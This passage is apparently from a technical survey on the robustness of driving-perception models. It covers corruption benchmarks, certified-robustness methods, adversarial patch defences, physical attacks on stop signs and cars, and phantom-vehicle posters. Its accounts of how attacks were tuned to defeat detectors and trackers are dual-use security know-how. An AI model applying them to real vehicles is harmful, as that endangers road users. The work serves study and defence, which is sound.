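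The individual rows are harder to interpret. Synthetic frost predicts performance in real fog better than synthetic fog does, although it only overlays a half-transparent picture of ice. Synthetic snow is the best predictor, though it doesn't look much like real snow. A corruption may predict real performance because it separates generally robust models from fragile ones, regardless of the weather it is named after. The weak result for night is less surprising, since changing the brightness uniformly adds no headlights, glare or sensor noise. These correlations are also uncertain unless many models were tested. With 20 models, an observed correlation of 0.349 would be compatible with true values from about −0.1 to 0.7.

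The engineer also can't judge from a correlation how well her model will perform. If every model scored exactly 20 points lower in real fog than in synthetic fog, the correlation would be perfect even though the synthetic scores were far too high.

Detection has no comparison on this scale. Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on clear or daytime scenes from BDD100k, a collection of driving videos, and tested it in other conditions. AP fell from 27.8% in clear weather to 27.6% in rain and 23.6% in snow, and from 30.0% by day to 21.5% at night. These losses are much smaller than those under synthetic corruption, but many of the "rainy" pictures show only wet roads. Adding repainted training pictures helped on both synthetic and real conditions, but it raised AP by 5.0 points on corrupted Cityscapes and by only 0.6 points in snow and 1.0 at night.

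*COCO-O* (2023) covers a wider range of natural changes. Its test pictures show COCO's object classes but differ from COCO's own pictures without the use of a corruption program. They are further from COCO than the synthetically corrupted version is, as measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of a network's features on two sets of pictures. In tests of over 100 detectors, detection transformers such as DETR were more vulnerable than traditional designs. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* found a similar pattern with synthetic corruptions. Transformer detectors scored highest on clean images but were no more robust than other kinds unless they had a large backbone.

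### Corruption in one part of the picture

All these tests corrupt the whole picture, while low sun or a splash of mud may spoil only one corner. Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues, in *Benchmarking the spatial robustness of DNNs via natural and adversarial localized corruptions*, a study in the 2026 volume of *Pattern Recognition*, corrupt only the area marked by a mask M:

x′ = c(x) · M + x · (1 − M)

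The mask M is 1 inside the corrupted area and 0 outside, and pixel accuracy is calculated separately for the two regions. If accuracy inside stays high, the model is using the clean surroundings to fill in the missing information. If accuracy outside falls, the corruption is also affecting predictions for clean pixels. One overall score would hide this difference. Suppose the corrupted area covers 10% of the image and accuracy starts at 90% everywhere. Overall accuracy falls to 81% whether accuracy drops to 0% inside the area alone or by 10 points outside it alone.

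Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues tested 14 models on Cityscapes and found that transformer-based models were robust to natural corruption in one area of the image, such as mud on the lens, while convolutional models were not. The order reversed when the researchers put an adversarial perturbation in the area instead. They attribute both results to the transformers' attention, which lets a model use information from elsewhere in the image but also spreads the effect of an attack to distant pixels. To balance the two weaknesses, they average the outputs of a transformer and a convolutional model, an approach they call promising.

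Their adversarial scores can overstate the damage an attacker could do to a single picture. The test runs several attacks in turn on the same area, aims each one at pixels that the earlier ones left correct, and counts a pixel as wrong if any attack flips it. Suppose the first attack erases only the pedestrian on the left and the second erases only the one on the right. The combined map then has no pedestrians, although neither attack erased both. SEA chooses one attack per picture, so a real attacker could achieve its score. The combined map is better read as showing which places are vulnerable to at least one attack.

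### Models that segment from a text prompt

Some newer segmentation models accept class names or other prompts instead of a fixed list of classes. They learn from far more varied data than Cityscapes or ADE20K, which might make them less sensitive to noise and blur. *Robustness Analysis on Foundational Segmentation Models* (2023) tested several on corrupted versions of COCO and ADE20K. Its relative score is the share of clean performance that a model keeps. Its absolute score is 1 minus the loss as a fraction of 100 points, so a 10-point loss gives a score of 0.90.

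| Semantic segmentation on ADE20K | Absolute | Relative |
|---|---|---|
| Mask2Former, ResNet-50 backbone | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Mask2Former, Swin-L backbone | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| ViT-Adapter-L | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| ODISE, which takes class names as text | 0.97 | 0.89 |

ODISE looks best by the absolute score, but mainly because its clean score is low. It lost 3 points, or 11% of its clean score, which implies a clean score of about 27%, roughly half that of Mask2Former with Swin-L. By the relative score, ODISE only ties with ViT-Adapter-L, a conventional model with a large backbone, and replacing ResNet-50 with Swin-L in Mask2Former makes a much bigger difference than text prompts do. In instance segmentation, which also separates individual objects, ODISE kept 79% of its clean score and GroundedSAM, which combines a text-prompted detector with the Segment Anything model, kept 73%. These models date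 from 2023 or earlier, so the figures don't establish how robust current promptable models are.

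## Certified robustness for single labels, pixels and boxes

A score under attack is only an upper bound on a model's robustness, while a certificate gives a lower bound. A certificate proves that no perturbation within a certain radius changes the model's answer for a particular image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly and whose certificates reach a given radius. A weak attack, like the one that made the AARD detector look robust, can't inflate this measure. But a certificate covers only the kind of change it was calculated for, so one for small ℓ2 perturbations doesn't guarantee robustness to fog.

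### Randomised smoothing for a classifier

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to certify a classifier of any size without analysing its layers. The method makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and takes the most common answer. This vote is a new, smoothed classifier:

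g(x) = the class c with the largest P( f(x + η) = c ), with η drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Here f is the original classifier and η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. If the most common class has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below R can change the vote:

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If all the remaining votes go to the runner-up, the formula simplifies to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25 and 90% agreement (p_A = 0.9), R is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

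The proof works because a perturbation δ shifts the cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote can't change much. Cohen and colleagues identified the classifier that would lose the most votes, and its agreement falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). In the example, a perturbation of size 0.16 lowers agreement from 90% to 74% at worst, and one of 0.32 lowers it to 50%, where another class could win.

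Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certificate is statistical. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the winning class and 100,000 more to estimate a lower bound on p_A, with at most a 0.1% chance of error. If the bound isn't above one half, the classifier abstains. Certifying each ImageNet image took 110 seconds. Sampling also limits the radius to about 3.8σ, even when all 100,000 copies are classified the same way.

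More noise allows a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise. On ImageNet, at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 3.0, certified accuracy was 49%, 37% and 12%, and the smoothed classifiers' ordinary accuracy was 67%, 57% and 44%. Newer systems first remove the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. For ImageNet, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million, and runs them on 10,000 noisy copies of each picture.

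### Two million decisions in one street image

In segmentation, votes have to be counted separately for each pixel. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) first considers voting on the whole map, which fails because two noisy copies of an image hardly ever produce exactly the same map. Certifying each pixel separately and using the smallest radius also fails, because one unstable pixel, such as one on the edge of a car, reduces the whole image's radius to zero.

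The SegCertify method sets a required level of agreement τ, such as 0.75, and labels a pixel only if the votes prove that its agreement exceeds τ. All labelled pixels share the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(τ). With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, this is 0.25 × 0.674, or about 0.17 for the whole image.

The remaining problem is that noisy copies can agree by chance. If a pixel's true agreement is only 0.75, n copies will all agree with probability 0.75ⁿ. For a single decision with an allowed error of 0.001, 25 unanimous copies are enough. A street image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels requires 2,097,152 decisions, so an error rate of 0.001 in each could produce about 2,100 false guarantees. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error by the number of pixels, which leaves about 5 in 10 billion for each. Each pixel then needs 75 unanimous copies, only three times as many, because the probability of chance agreement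 falls exponentially with the number of copies.

Noise makes unanimity hard to reach, so Fischer and colleagues took 100 noisy copies of each image and allowed some disagreement. By the same calculation, 89 of the 100 must agree for a single decision, and 98 with the Bonferroni correction. They used the slightly more lenient Holm correction, which tests the pixels with the most agreement first and divides the allowed error probability among those still to be tested. Once about 77% of the pixels have passed, 97 votes are enough.

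A higher τ gives a larger radius but needs more copies. At τ = 0.95 the radius is 0.41, and each pixel needs 419 unanimous copies under Bonferroni correction. Certified accuracy fell sharply when Fischer and colleagues raised τ above 0.92 with only 300 copies, because beyond a certain point even a pixel with 300 identical votes couldn't pass.

The table shows their results for 100 Cityscapes images. At quarter scale, the model shrinks the noisy image to a quarter of its width and height, segments it, and enlarges the resulting map.

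| Model | ℓ2 radius | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | Unlabelled | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, full scale | none | 97% | 81% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Trained with noise, full scale | none | 91% | 57% | 0% | 0.5 |
| SegCertify, full scale, σ = 0.25 | 0.17 | 88% | 59% | 11% | 93 |
| SegCertify, full scale, σ = 0.5 | 0.34 | 34% | 6% | 40% | 92 |
| SegCertify, quarter scale, σ = 0.5 | 0.34 | 82% | 43% | 13% | 71 |
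| SegCertify, quarter scale, σ = 0.5, τ = 0.95 | 0.82 | 77% | 38% | 20% | 230 |

Most of the loss in mIoU comes from training the model on noisy images, before any certification. Shrinking the image helps at σ = 0.5 because it averages out much of the noise. Cohen and colleagues predicted this for classifiers, arguing that larger images tolerate more noise and so allow larger certified radii.

Fischer and colleagues prove only that a labelled pixel's most common class stays the same under any perturbation within the radius, although they state their theorem for the pixel's output. At the edge of the radius, agreement on that class may have fallen from 75% to just over 50%, and SegCertify would then leave the pixel unlabelled. Cohen and colleagues similarly warn that an attacker can force a classifier to abstain. The engineer's system would therefore have to treat an unlabelled region on the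 road as a possible pedestrian.

### Median smoothing for boxes

A box coordinate is a number, so there is no majority vote to take. Averaging the coordinate over noisy copies gives weak guarantees, because a few wild predictions can move an average a long way. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, use the median instead. If an attacker may make a change of ℓ2 norm ε, the median after the attack must lie between two percentiles of the predictions on the unattacked picture:

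lower = Φ(−ε/σ), upper = Φ(ε/σ)

With their settings, ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, these are about the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. If those percentiles for the left edge of a pedestrian's box are pixels 96 and 104, no permitted attack can move the edge's median outside those limits. A box counts as certified if its class can't change and its IoU with the true box stays at 0.5 or more for every combination of the limits. If the median box is exactly right and only its left and right sides can move, each by up to 4 pixels, the IoU stays at or above 22/30, or 0.73, for a pedestrian 30 pixels wide but can drop to 0.2 for one 10 pixels wide.

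Medians are hard to calculate for a detector because it returns different numbers of boxes for different noisy copies of an image. If it misses the first pedestrian in one copy, the second becomes first in the list, and the median for "left edge of the first box" mixes coordinates from two people. Chiang and colleagues sort the boxes by position and group them by class and by cell of a three-by-three grid, so a missed dog no longer affects the list of cars. They fill empty places in each list with infinity, so a box that appears in too few copies has no finite limits.

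The test on COCO used 2,000 noisy copies per picture and a denoiser in front of the detector. Without any attack, smoothing lowered the AP50 of YOLOv3, a one-stage detector, from 48.7% to 32.0%. Its certified AP50 was only 4.2%. Without the bins it was 1.2%, and without the denoiser it was 0.4%. Faster R-CNN had a slightly higher AP50 before smoothing, 50.5%, but a certified AP50 of only 1.5%.

Part of the shortfall comes from the proof, because Chiang and colleagues have to assume that every box an attack might create does appear when they calculate certified precision. When they attacked the smoothed detector with DAG, its recall fell by only 1.1%, and they conclude that the bound is probably quite loose. But the attack was weak, since it ran for 20 steps and estimated each gradient from five noisy copies, so the detector's real robustness could be anywhere between the two results.

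### Lipschitz networks

Smoothing is slow because it needs so many copies. The alternative is to build a network whose output can change only slowly. A network f is L-Lipschitz if

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖δ‖₂

for every picture and every perturbation. If L is 1 and the top logit leads the next by M, no perturbation smaller than M/√2 can change the class, so a lead of 0.2 certifies a radius of 0.14. The proof takes one run of the network and involves no chance. Multiplying the limits of all the layers gives a limit for the whole network, but for ordinary networks this product is far too large to be useful. Developers therefore build the layers from orthogonal matrices, which rotate their input without stretching it.

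Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, applied this to DeepLabV3. Their certificate limits how many pixels an attacker can flip. The squares of the flipped pixels' individual radii can't add up to more than the square of the attacker's budget, so if every pixel has a radius of 0.01, an attacker with a budget of 0.17 can flip at most 289 pixels (17²). On Cityscapes images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, they certified 77.3% pixel accuracy at a radius of 0.17 in about 0.1 seconds per image. SegCertify, run on an ordinary network and with unlabelled pixels counted as errors, reached 84.8% but took 63 seconds.

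SegCertify identifies which pixels are safe, while the Lipschitz certificate gives only a limit on how many could change. In an image of a million pixels, 289 changed pixels would hardly affect the accuracy, but they could cover most of a distant pedestrian. Massena and colleagues also calculated the limit for a single class, polyps in endoscopy images. At a radius of 0.1, they could guarantee only that the model would find 39% of the polyp pixels.

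### What LipSSD guarantees

Lébé and colleagues build most of LipSSD, their constrained version of the SSD detector, in the same way. Its backbone, extra layers and classification head use orthogonal convolutions, an activation function that sorts values instead of setting some to zero, and pooling that preserves the size of the signal. They leave the box head unconstrained because it is unclear how well Lipschitz networks can predict coordinates. They also leave the score threshold and non-maximum suppression unchanged. The limit on the class scores therefore doesn't extend to the final boxes. They state that LipSSD is not a certified detector, and all its robustness scores come from attacks.

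The table lists AP50 for the ordinary detector first, then for the constrained one. LARD contains simulated views of runways from an approaching aircraft. LipFCOS applies the same idea to FCOS.

| Detector, data set and ℓ2 budget | Clean | A_cls | A_reg |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipSSD, PASCAL VOC, 3 | 78.7% → 56.6% | 1.8% → 16.6% | 2.6% → 33.2% |
| LipSSD, KITTI, 1 | 79.8% → 76.8% | 22.9% → 65.3% | 27.5% → 70.4% |
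| LipSSD, LARD, 1 | 95.1% → 94.8% | 2.6% → 22.4% | 1.6% → 20.3% |
| LipFCOS, LARD, 1 | 96.5% → 88.8% | 16.0% → 67.1% | 2.2% → 37.4% |

The constraint helps under both attacks, even though A_reg targets the unconstrained box head. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that a detector's robustness depends mostly on its backbone. But the orthogonal layers can't start from standard pretrained ImageNet weights, which may explain part of the large drop in accuracy on clean PASCAL VOC images. Training also takes about twice as long as training an ordinary SSD, though running the finished detector takes no more computation.

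### Comparing certified scores

The strongest recent results for Lipschitz classifiers come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which scaled these networks to two billion parameters. The last column of the table shows how much a perturbation at the certified radius would change each brightness value, on the 0–255 scale, if it were spread evenly over an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

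| Data set and method | ℓ2 radius | Certified score | Brightness steps per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 0.14 | 81.7% accuracy | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 0.42 | 55.8% accuracy | 1.95 |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt | 0.14 | 41.2% accuracy | 0.09 |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt | 1.0 | 22.4% accuracy | 0.66 |
| ImageNet, smoothing (2019) | 1.0 | 37% accuracy | 0.66 |
| Cityscapes, SegCertify | 0.17 | 88% pixel accuracy | 0.02 |
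| COCO, median smoothing | 0.36 | 4.2% AP50 | varies |

The two ImageNet rows at a radius of 1.0 are the fairest comparison. Smoothing from 2019 beats the 2026 Lipschitz network by almost 15 points, but smoothing was tested on only 500 pictures and its guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the two ImageNet radii, so their two scores come from different networks.

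The 88% for Cityscapes doesn't show that pixels are easier to certify than whole images, because the mIoU for the same run is only 59% and the radius is tiny for an image of this size. An ℓ∞ attack at 4/255 can produce a change whose ℓ2 norm is about 230 times that radius. Even for the smaller images in ImageNet, an ℓ2 certificate would need a radius of 6.09 to cover that attack.

Radii in other norms can't be compared directly with ℓ2 radii. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 84.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 includes all the perturbations within that limit and many more, so the ℓ1 guarantee covers less. The method also replaces the network with a linear approximation around each picture, so the proof may not hold exactly for the network itself.

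The COCO score is from 2020, and detection has no certified result on the scale of LipNeXt's. Lébé and colleagues describe two later attempts at formal proofs, one for detectors that find a single object and one for runway crops of 128 by 128 pixels.

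## Patches, physical objects and errors that matter for safety

Most of the attacks described so far assume an attacker who can change every brightness value in a picture by a few steps. Hardly anybody can do this on a road, because they would have to alter the picture after the camera takes it and before the detector processes it. Such access is conceivable, since Li and colleagues' survey of attacks on robots and vehicles lists a 2024 attack, HitM, that intercepts camera data before the operating system receives it. But someone who controls the camera feed could replace the whole picture with one of an empty street, so there is little reason to expect them to stay within 8 steps out of 255.

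Researchers who keep using small budgets usually defend them as a worst-case measure rather than a model of a real attacker. A change this small doesn't alter what the picture shows, so a model that changes its answer is wrong, and the tester doesn't have to guess what attackers will do. This argument applies only to changes within the budget, and a printed patch is far outside it. A patch of 60 by 60 pixels covers 2% of a 416-by-416 picture. If it moves every value it covers by half the brightness range, the ℓ2 norm of the change is 52, while the largest change allowed by an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 has a norm of 22.6. A detector that withstands the small changes may still fail when a pedestrian carries a patch, and the reverse is also possible.

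Attacks that use physical objects are limited because people can see the objects, which cover only part of the scene and have to work from many distances and angles and in different light. Li and colleagues' table of attacks on vision systems has 29 entries. The 14 physical attacks target classifiers, detectors and trackers, while the three attacks on segmentation models are all digital, like the localised perturbations tested on Cityscapes. The evidence on physical attacks is therefore mostly about detectors.

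### Finding a patch and restoring a detection

Many defences against patches try to find the patch and remove it before the detector runs. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defences under the same conditions, using 13 attacks and 11 detectors. They made 94,000 attacked pictures by placing 94 kinds of patch on pictures from COCO and INRIA-Person, a set of photographs of people. The main test used patches that hide people. The attacker had full access to the detector but did not take the defence into account.

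The table gives AP50 for "person". The last column is the lowest score for any combination of detector and attack.

| Defence | What it relies on | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.7% | – |
| NutNet | a generative model | 76.5% | 55.8% |
| PAD | patch segmentation | 76.1% | 41.0% |
| NAPGuard | patch detection | 75.9% | 46.9% |
| LGS | smoothing of strong pixel variation | 71.6% | 29.6% |
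| Adyolo | patch detection | 63.1% | 26.6% |
| SAC | patch segmentation | 60.9% | 20.6% |
| Jedi | high image entropy | 58.9% | 19.0% |
| Zmask | unusually strong features | 56.7% | 6.4% |
| DIFFender | a diffusion model | 56.2% | 12.0% |

The three best defences have almost the same mean, but their lowest scores differ by up to 15 points. An attacker will look for the weakest combination, so the lowest score, in the last column, is a better guide than the mean. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per picture, and a car at 30 mph travels 400 metres in that time.

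NAPGuard locates patches far more accurately than the other defences, but NutNet, which is only average at locating them, restores detection better. Accurate location doesn't guarantee detection, because the detector still has to recognise the person after the defence has painted over part of the picture. PAD sometimes mistakes people for patches, so it can remove the person along with the patch. Defences find large patches more easily than small ones, but detection afterwards is worse with large patches, presumably because less of the person remains visible. Some earlier studies scored defences only by how well they located patches, but Zheng and colleagues recommend scoring detection of the attacked object instead.

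A defence can do more harm than the patch. YOLOv7, the detector least affected by the attacks, had an average AP50 of 65.1% with no defence, 63.7% with NutNet and 56.5% with DIFFender.

Zheng and colleagues also report that defences do badly against natural-looking patches, such as one that resembles a dog. In their results, the defences add little against GNAP, an attack of this kind, partly because it does little damage, so this weakness matters less than it seems. Without any defence, AP50 is 73.5% under GNAP but 33.9% under AdvPatch, whose patches look like noise. With each of the six defences in this comparison, people were easier to detect under GNAP than under any of the three attacks with less natural patches.

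The ranking changes when the attacker knows about the defence. Adaptive attacks bypassed SAC easily and LGS as well, while PAD was largely unaffected and DIFFender resisted better than NutNet. Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's result to its large segmentation model, which makes useful gradients hard to obtain, and DIFFender's to its random steps. Hidden gradients and random steps can make a weak defence look robust, as they do with classifiers, so a better adaptive attack might defeat both defences. The resistance of Zmask and Jedi is more reassuring because they look for properties that a patch seems to need in order to work, so an attacker who suppresses those properties also weakens the patch. However, their scores were low even before the adaptive attacks.

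Two of the 11 defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, have proofs of robustness that hold even against attackers who adapt to the defence, provided that the patches stay within an assumed number and size. Against a single patch from the T-SEA attack, YOLOv3 had an AP50 of about 69% with these defences, compared with 87% with NutNet. NutNet's result doesn't show how it would perform in the worst case, because the attack was not designed to get around it.

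More varied training data helps some defences handle types of patch they weren't trained on. Retraining on the new data set raised SAC's AP50 on one such type from 4% to 71%, but raised Adyolo's only from 18% to 22%.

Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 patches and photographed them with a phone at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres. The patches had less effect from farther away. Defences worked worst when the camera faced the patch almost directly, and PAD fell behind many of the others. These distances are more relevant to a security camera or a slow robot than to a car. A car braking hard from 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop, so a patch that works only within 9 metres would take effect too late to change whether the car can stop before reaching it.

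### From missed frames to missed stops

In a self-driving car, a tracker links detections across frames and keeps an object in memory for a while if the detector misses it. A planner then selects an action, and a controller operates the brakes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, traced detection errors through all these stages. They filmed printed stop signs that carried published attacks, measured how often four detectors missed them at each distance, and reproduced those rates in a driving simulator.

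On average, the attacks hid the sign in about 45% of frames, but the simulated car never ran a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph. Most of the misses occurred while the car still had plenty of time to stop. At 30 mph, for example, the car had to start braking about 15 metres before the stop line, and one of the attacked detectors still found the sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres.

Whether an attack makes a car run a stop sign depends on the car's brakes as well as its detector. One attack on YOLOv5 hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 30 metres and in almost none within 20. From 35 mph, a car braking at 6 m/s² needs 20 metres to stop, and it stopped in time in every run. A car braking at 3.4 m/s² needs 36 metres. With the same detector errors, it ran the sign in 20% or 50% of runs, depending on the tracker's settings.

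Wang and colleagues then revised the attacks to work best at the distances that determine whether the car stops. On YOLOv5, the share of missed frames rose from 41% to 62%, while violations rose from none to 80% of runs at 30 mph and 100% at 35 mph. A moderate increase in missed frames can therefore accompany a much larger increase in violations.

Stop signs were also easier for the car to handle than pedestrians. In the same simulator, an older attack that prints a pattern on a pedestrian's T-shirt led to a collision in 47% of runs, without any changes to the attack. With YOLOv5, the collision rate was 0% at 25 mph, 10% at 30 mph and 60% at 35 mph.

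The simulation may understate the danger of missed detections. It dropped each detection at random, but real misses cluster in consecutive frames because neighbouring frames look alike, and long streaks of misses cause a tracker to drop an object. Baidu Apollo, a driving system whose settings the study used, deletes an object after six missed frames in a row. If a detector misses 60% of frames independently, the chance that it misses any given six in a row is only 5%. Each setting was also simulated only ten times, and ten simulations without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 26%.

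### Attacks on cars that people can buy

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs could consistently mislead the sign recognition of a commercial car. In a later test with more cars, attacks mostly failed. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues, including several members of the stop-sign team, tried three published hiding attacks on four recent car models from best-selling brands. They had no access to the cars' software, so they prepared the attacks on two public detectors. Of 30 combinations of attack, public detector, car and sign, 28 failed every time and two succeeded in all three runs. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 52% on detectors other than the one the attack was made for.

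After detecting a sign for as little as one second, three of the four cars kept it in memory until they had driven past its position, even if someone had removed the sign a minute earlier. The usual tests don't account for this. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attack that makes the car report a nonexistent sign has to succeed only once.

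If an approach has n such moments and the attack succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others, the chances for the whole approach are

hiding: pⁿ, inventing: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a system remembers any sign it detects, and an attack has an independent 50% chance of success in each of 10 frames. An attacker trying to hide a real sign must succeed in every frame, which happens in 0.1% of approaches. Making the system detect a nonexistent sign takes only one successful frame, which happens in 99.9% of approaches. When Wang and colleagues rescored older hiding attacks to account for this memory, some with reported success rates of 50% to 90% dropped to 6.6% or less, even with full access to the detector.

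Memory doesn't explain why most attacks failed on these four cars, because the one car without memory resisted all six attacks tried on it, and the only car that any attack fooled had memory. The difference between the public detectors and the cars' own software seems a likelier reason. The tests took place in sunshine at 5 mph, with three runs per combination, so they don't cover normal driving.

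The engineer can't rely on this kind of memory for pedestrians because a person seen a minute ago, unlike a sign, may have moved. Ordinary object trackers keep a lost object in memory for at most about three seconds.

### Ghost vehicles and misleading lane marks

Detecting an object that isn't there can also be dangerous, since a car may brake hard for it. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, tested posters on the road surface against detectors that use cameras to locate objects in three dimensions. They counted an attempt as successful if the detector reported an object with its centre within 2 metres of the poster. They ignored IoU because a phantom car is a hazard whatever its exact size and direction.

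In digital tests on driving scenes, the posters produced ghost vehicles in 37% to 63% of attempts, depending on the detector. Without a poster, the rate at the same places was 1.2% to 1.5%. With a stricter limit of half a metre, the posters' success rate fell to between 8% and 29%. A flat photograph of a real vehicle also fooled the detectors in 6% to 45% of attempts. On one detector it worked nearly as well as the adversarial poster, so some of the weakness does not depend on adversarial patterns.

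These rates include every detection with a confidence above 0.1, and a higher threshold would produce fewer ghost detections. They also come from single frames, whereas Apollo's tracker accepts an object only after four detections in a row.

Harmless road features can cause similar trouble for lane-following systems. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven lane detectors on simulated scenes with shadows, tyre marks, reflections and other things that look like lane lines or cover them. Accuracy, the share of lane points in the right place, fell by only 5.3 points on average, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall for whole lanes, fell by 10.5. A lane counts as found only if more than 85% of its points are within 20 pixels of the true ones, so a drop from 90% to 84% lowers accuracy by 6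 points but makes the whole lane count as missed.

The effect on driving was much larger. In eight selected scenes, LMDrive, a driving system built on a vision-language model, left its path in 77.5% of tests with illusions and 11.25% of tests without them. Zhang and colleagues also rebuilt four routes on a tabletop course and ran small robot vehicles on them, using shadows and road damage as the illusions.

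| Vehicle and software | Mean loss of score in the benchmark | Completed runs, clean | Completed runs, with illusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| JetBot, LaneATT lane detector | 5.3 points (accuracy) | 32 of 40 | 9 of 40 |
| LIMO, Dolphins vision-language model | 1.4 points (rating of its answers by ChatGPT) | 23 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

No one could have predicted these failures from the average scores, but the table doesn't show that a loss of 1.4 points always leads to crashes. The researchers chose the routes, the benchmark averages include mild illusions, and JetBot had only three steering commands, which it updated twice a second.

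### How an average hides a pedestrian

A pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 tall fills 4,000 of the 2,097,152 pixels in a 2,048 by 1,024 Cityscapes photograph, or 0.19%. If an attack erases her from the predicted segmentation and leaves the rest unchanged, pixel accuracy falls by at most 0.19 points, a drop too small for many papers to report.

Reporting a score for each class helps, but it can still hide missed pedestrians. Suppose the test images contain a million "person" pixels, all labeled correctly, and an attack then erases ten pedestrians of about 4,000 pixels each. The IoU for "person" falls from 100% to 96%, and the mean over the 19 Cityscapes classes falls by only 0.2 points. Counting missed people instead of pixels would show the loss more clearly. The count should also be split by size, because adversarially trained detectors lose far more of their accuracy on small objects, and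 robust segmentation models may have the same bias.

Pixel scores also give the most weight to nearby objects, even those too close for a car to stop in time. In a simple camera model, an object's height in pixels is its real height multiplied by the focal length and divided by its distance. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall appears 100 pixels tall at 34 metres and 400 at 8.5 metres, so the person fills 16 times as many pixels at the nearer distance. At 35 mph, no car in the stop-sign study could have stopped within 8.5 metres, but one that braked hard could have stopped within 34 metres.

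A test can correct for this by weighting errors by distance. A simple version counts only the misses between the distance at which the car has to start braking and the farthest distance at which the detector normally finds the object. In the stop-sign study, the original attack on YOLOv5 hid the sign in 41% of frames overall but in only 27% of frames within this range, so the overall average made the attack look more dangerous than it was.

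How long a failure lasts also matters. Two detectors that each miss a pedestrian in 10 of 100 frames both have 90% recall, even if one misses every tenth frame and the other misses ten in a row. A tracker that drops a pedestrian after six consecutive misses would lose this one only with the second detector. At 35 mph and 20 frames per second, a car travels almost 8 metres during those ten frames. Measuring the longest run of misses for each pedestrian requires video rather than separate photographs.

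Planner-based metrics score a detector by how much its errors change a planned route. The tester runs a planner with the true positions of all objects, then with the positions the detector reported, and compares the two routes. Missing a car parked behind a fence doesn't change the route, but missing a pedestrian at the kerb may remove a planned stop. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020), by Philion and colleagues, introduced such a score for 3D detection. People without special training who judged detection errors agreed with this score significantly more often than with the existing metrics.

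The drawback is that the score depends on the planner. Missing a pedestrian may barely change the plan of a cautious planner that slows down near every crossing, but may completely change the route of a faster one. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), which proposes another metric of this kind, therefore advises testers to validate the planner first and to compare scores only if they come from the same planner. An engineer should use the planner from her own car, and test it with that car's driving speeds and brakes.

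## Do model rankings agree across tasks and tests?

The engineer can't learn from any small benchmark how often her own car would miss a pedestrian, but a benchmark could still save her work if it ranked methods in the right order. Even if every defence scored far lower on her detector than on CIFAR-10, she could ignore the CIFAR-10 percentages and choose from the ranking, as long as the best defence on CIFAR-10 was also the best on her detector.

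Model rankings stay much the same under some changes of test. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) compares classifiers on the original ImageNet pictures and on newly collected ones. In one comparison, which counts an answer as correct if the true label is among the model's five best guesses, none of the top 13 classifiers moved by more than one place, and their accuracy hardly changed. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses two other data sets, LAIONet and ImageNot, on which classifiers scored much lower than on ImageNet but kept a stable order. However, all these tests measured classification, and none involved attacks on the pictures.

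### Measuring agreement between two rankings

The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / ( n(n² − 1) )

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The table gives an invented example with five defences.

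| Defence | Classifier, attacked | Rank | Detector, attacked | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1 | 30% | 2 | 1 |
| B | 66% | 2 | 32% | 1 | 1 |
| C | 61% | 3 | 25% | 3 | 0 |
| D | 57% | 4 | 11% | 5 | 1 |
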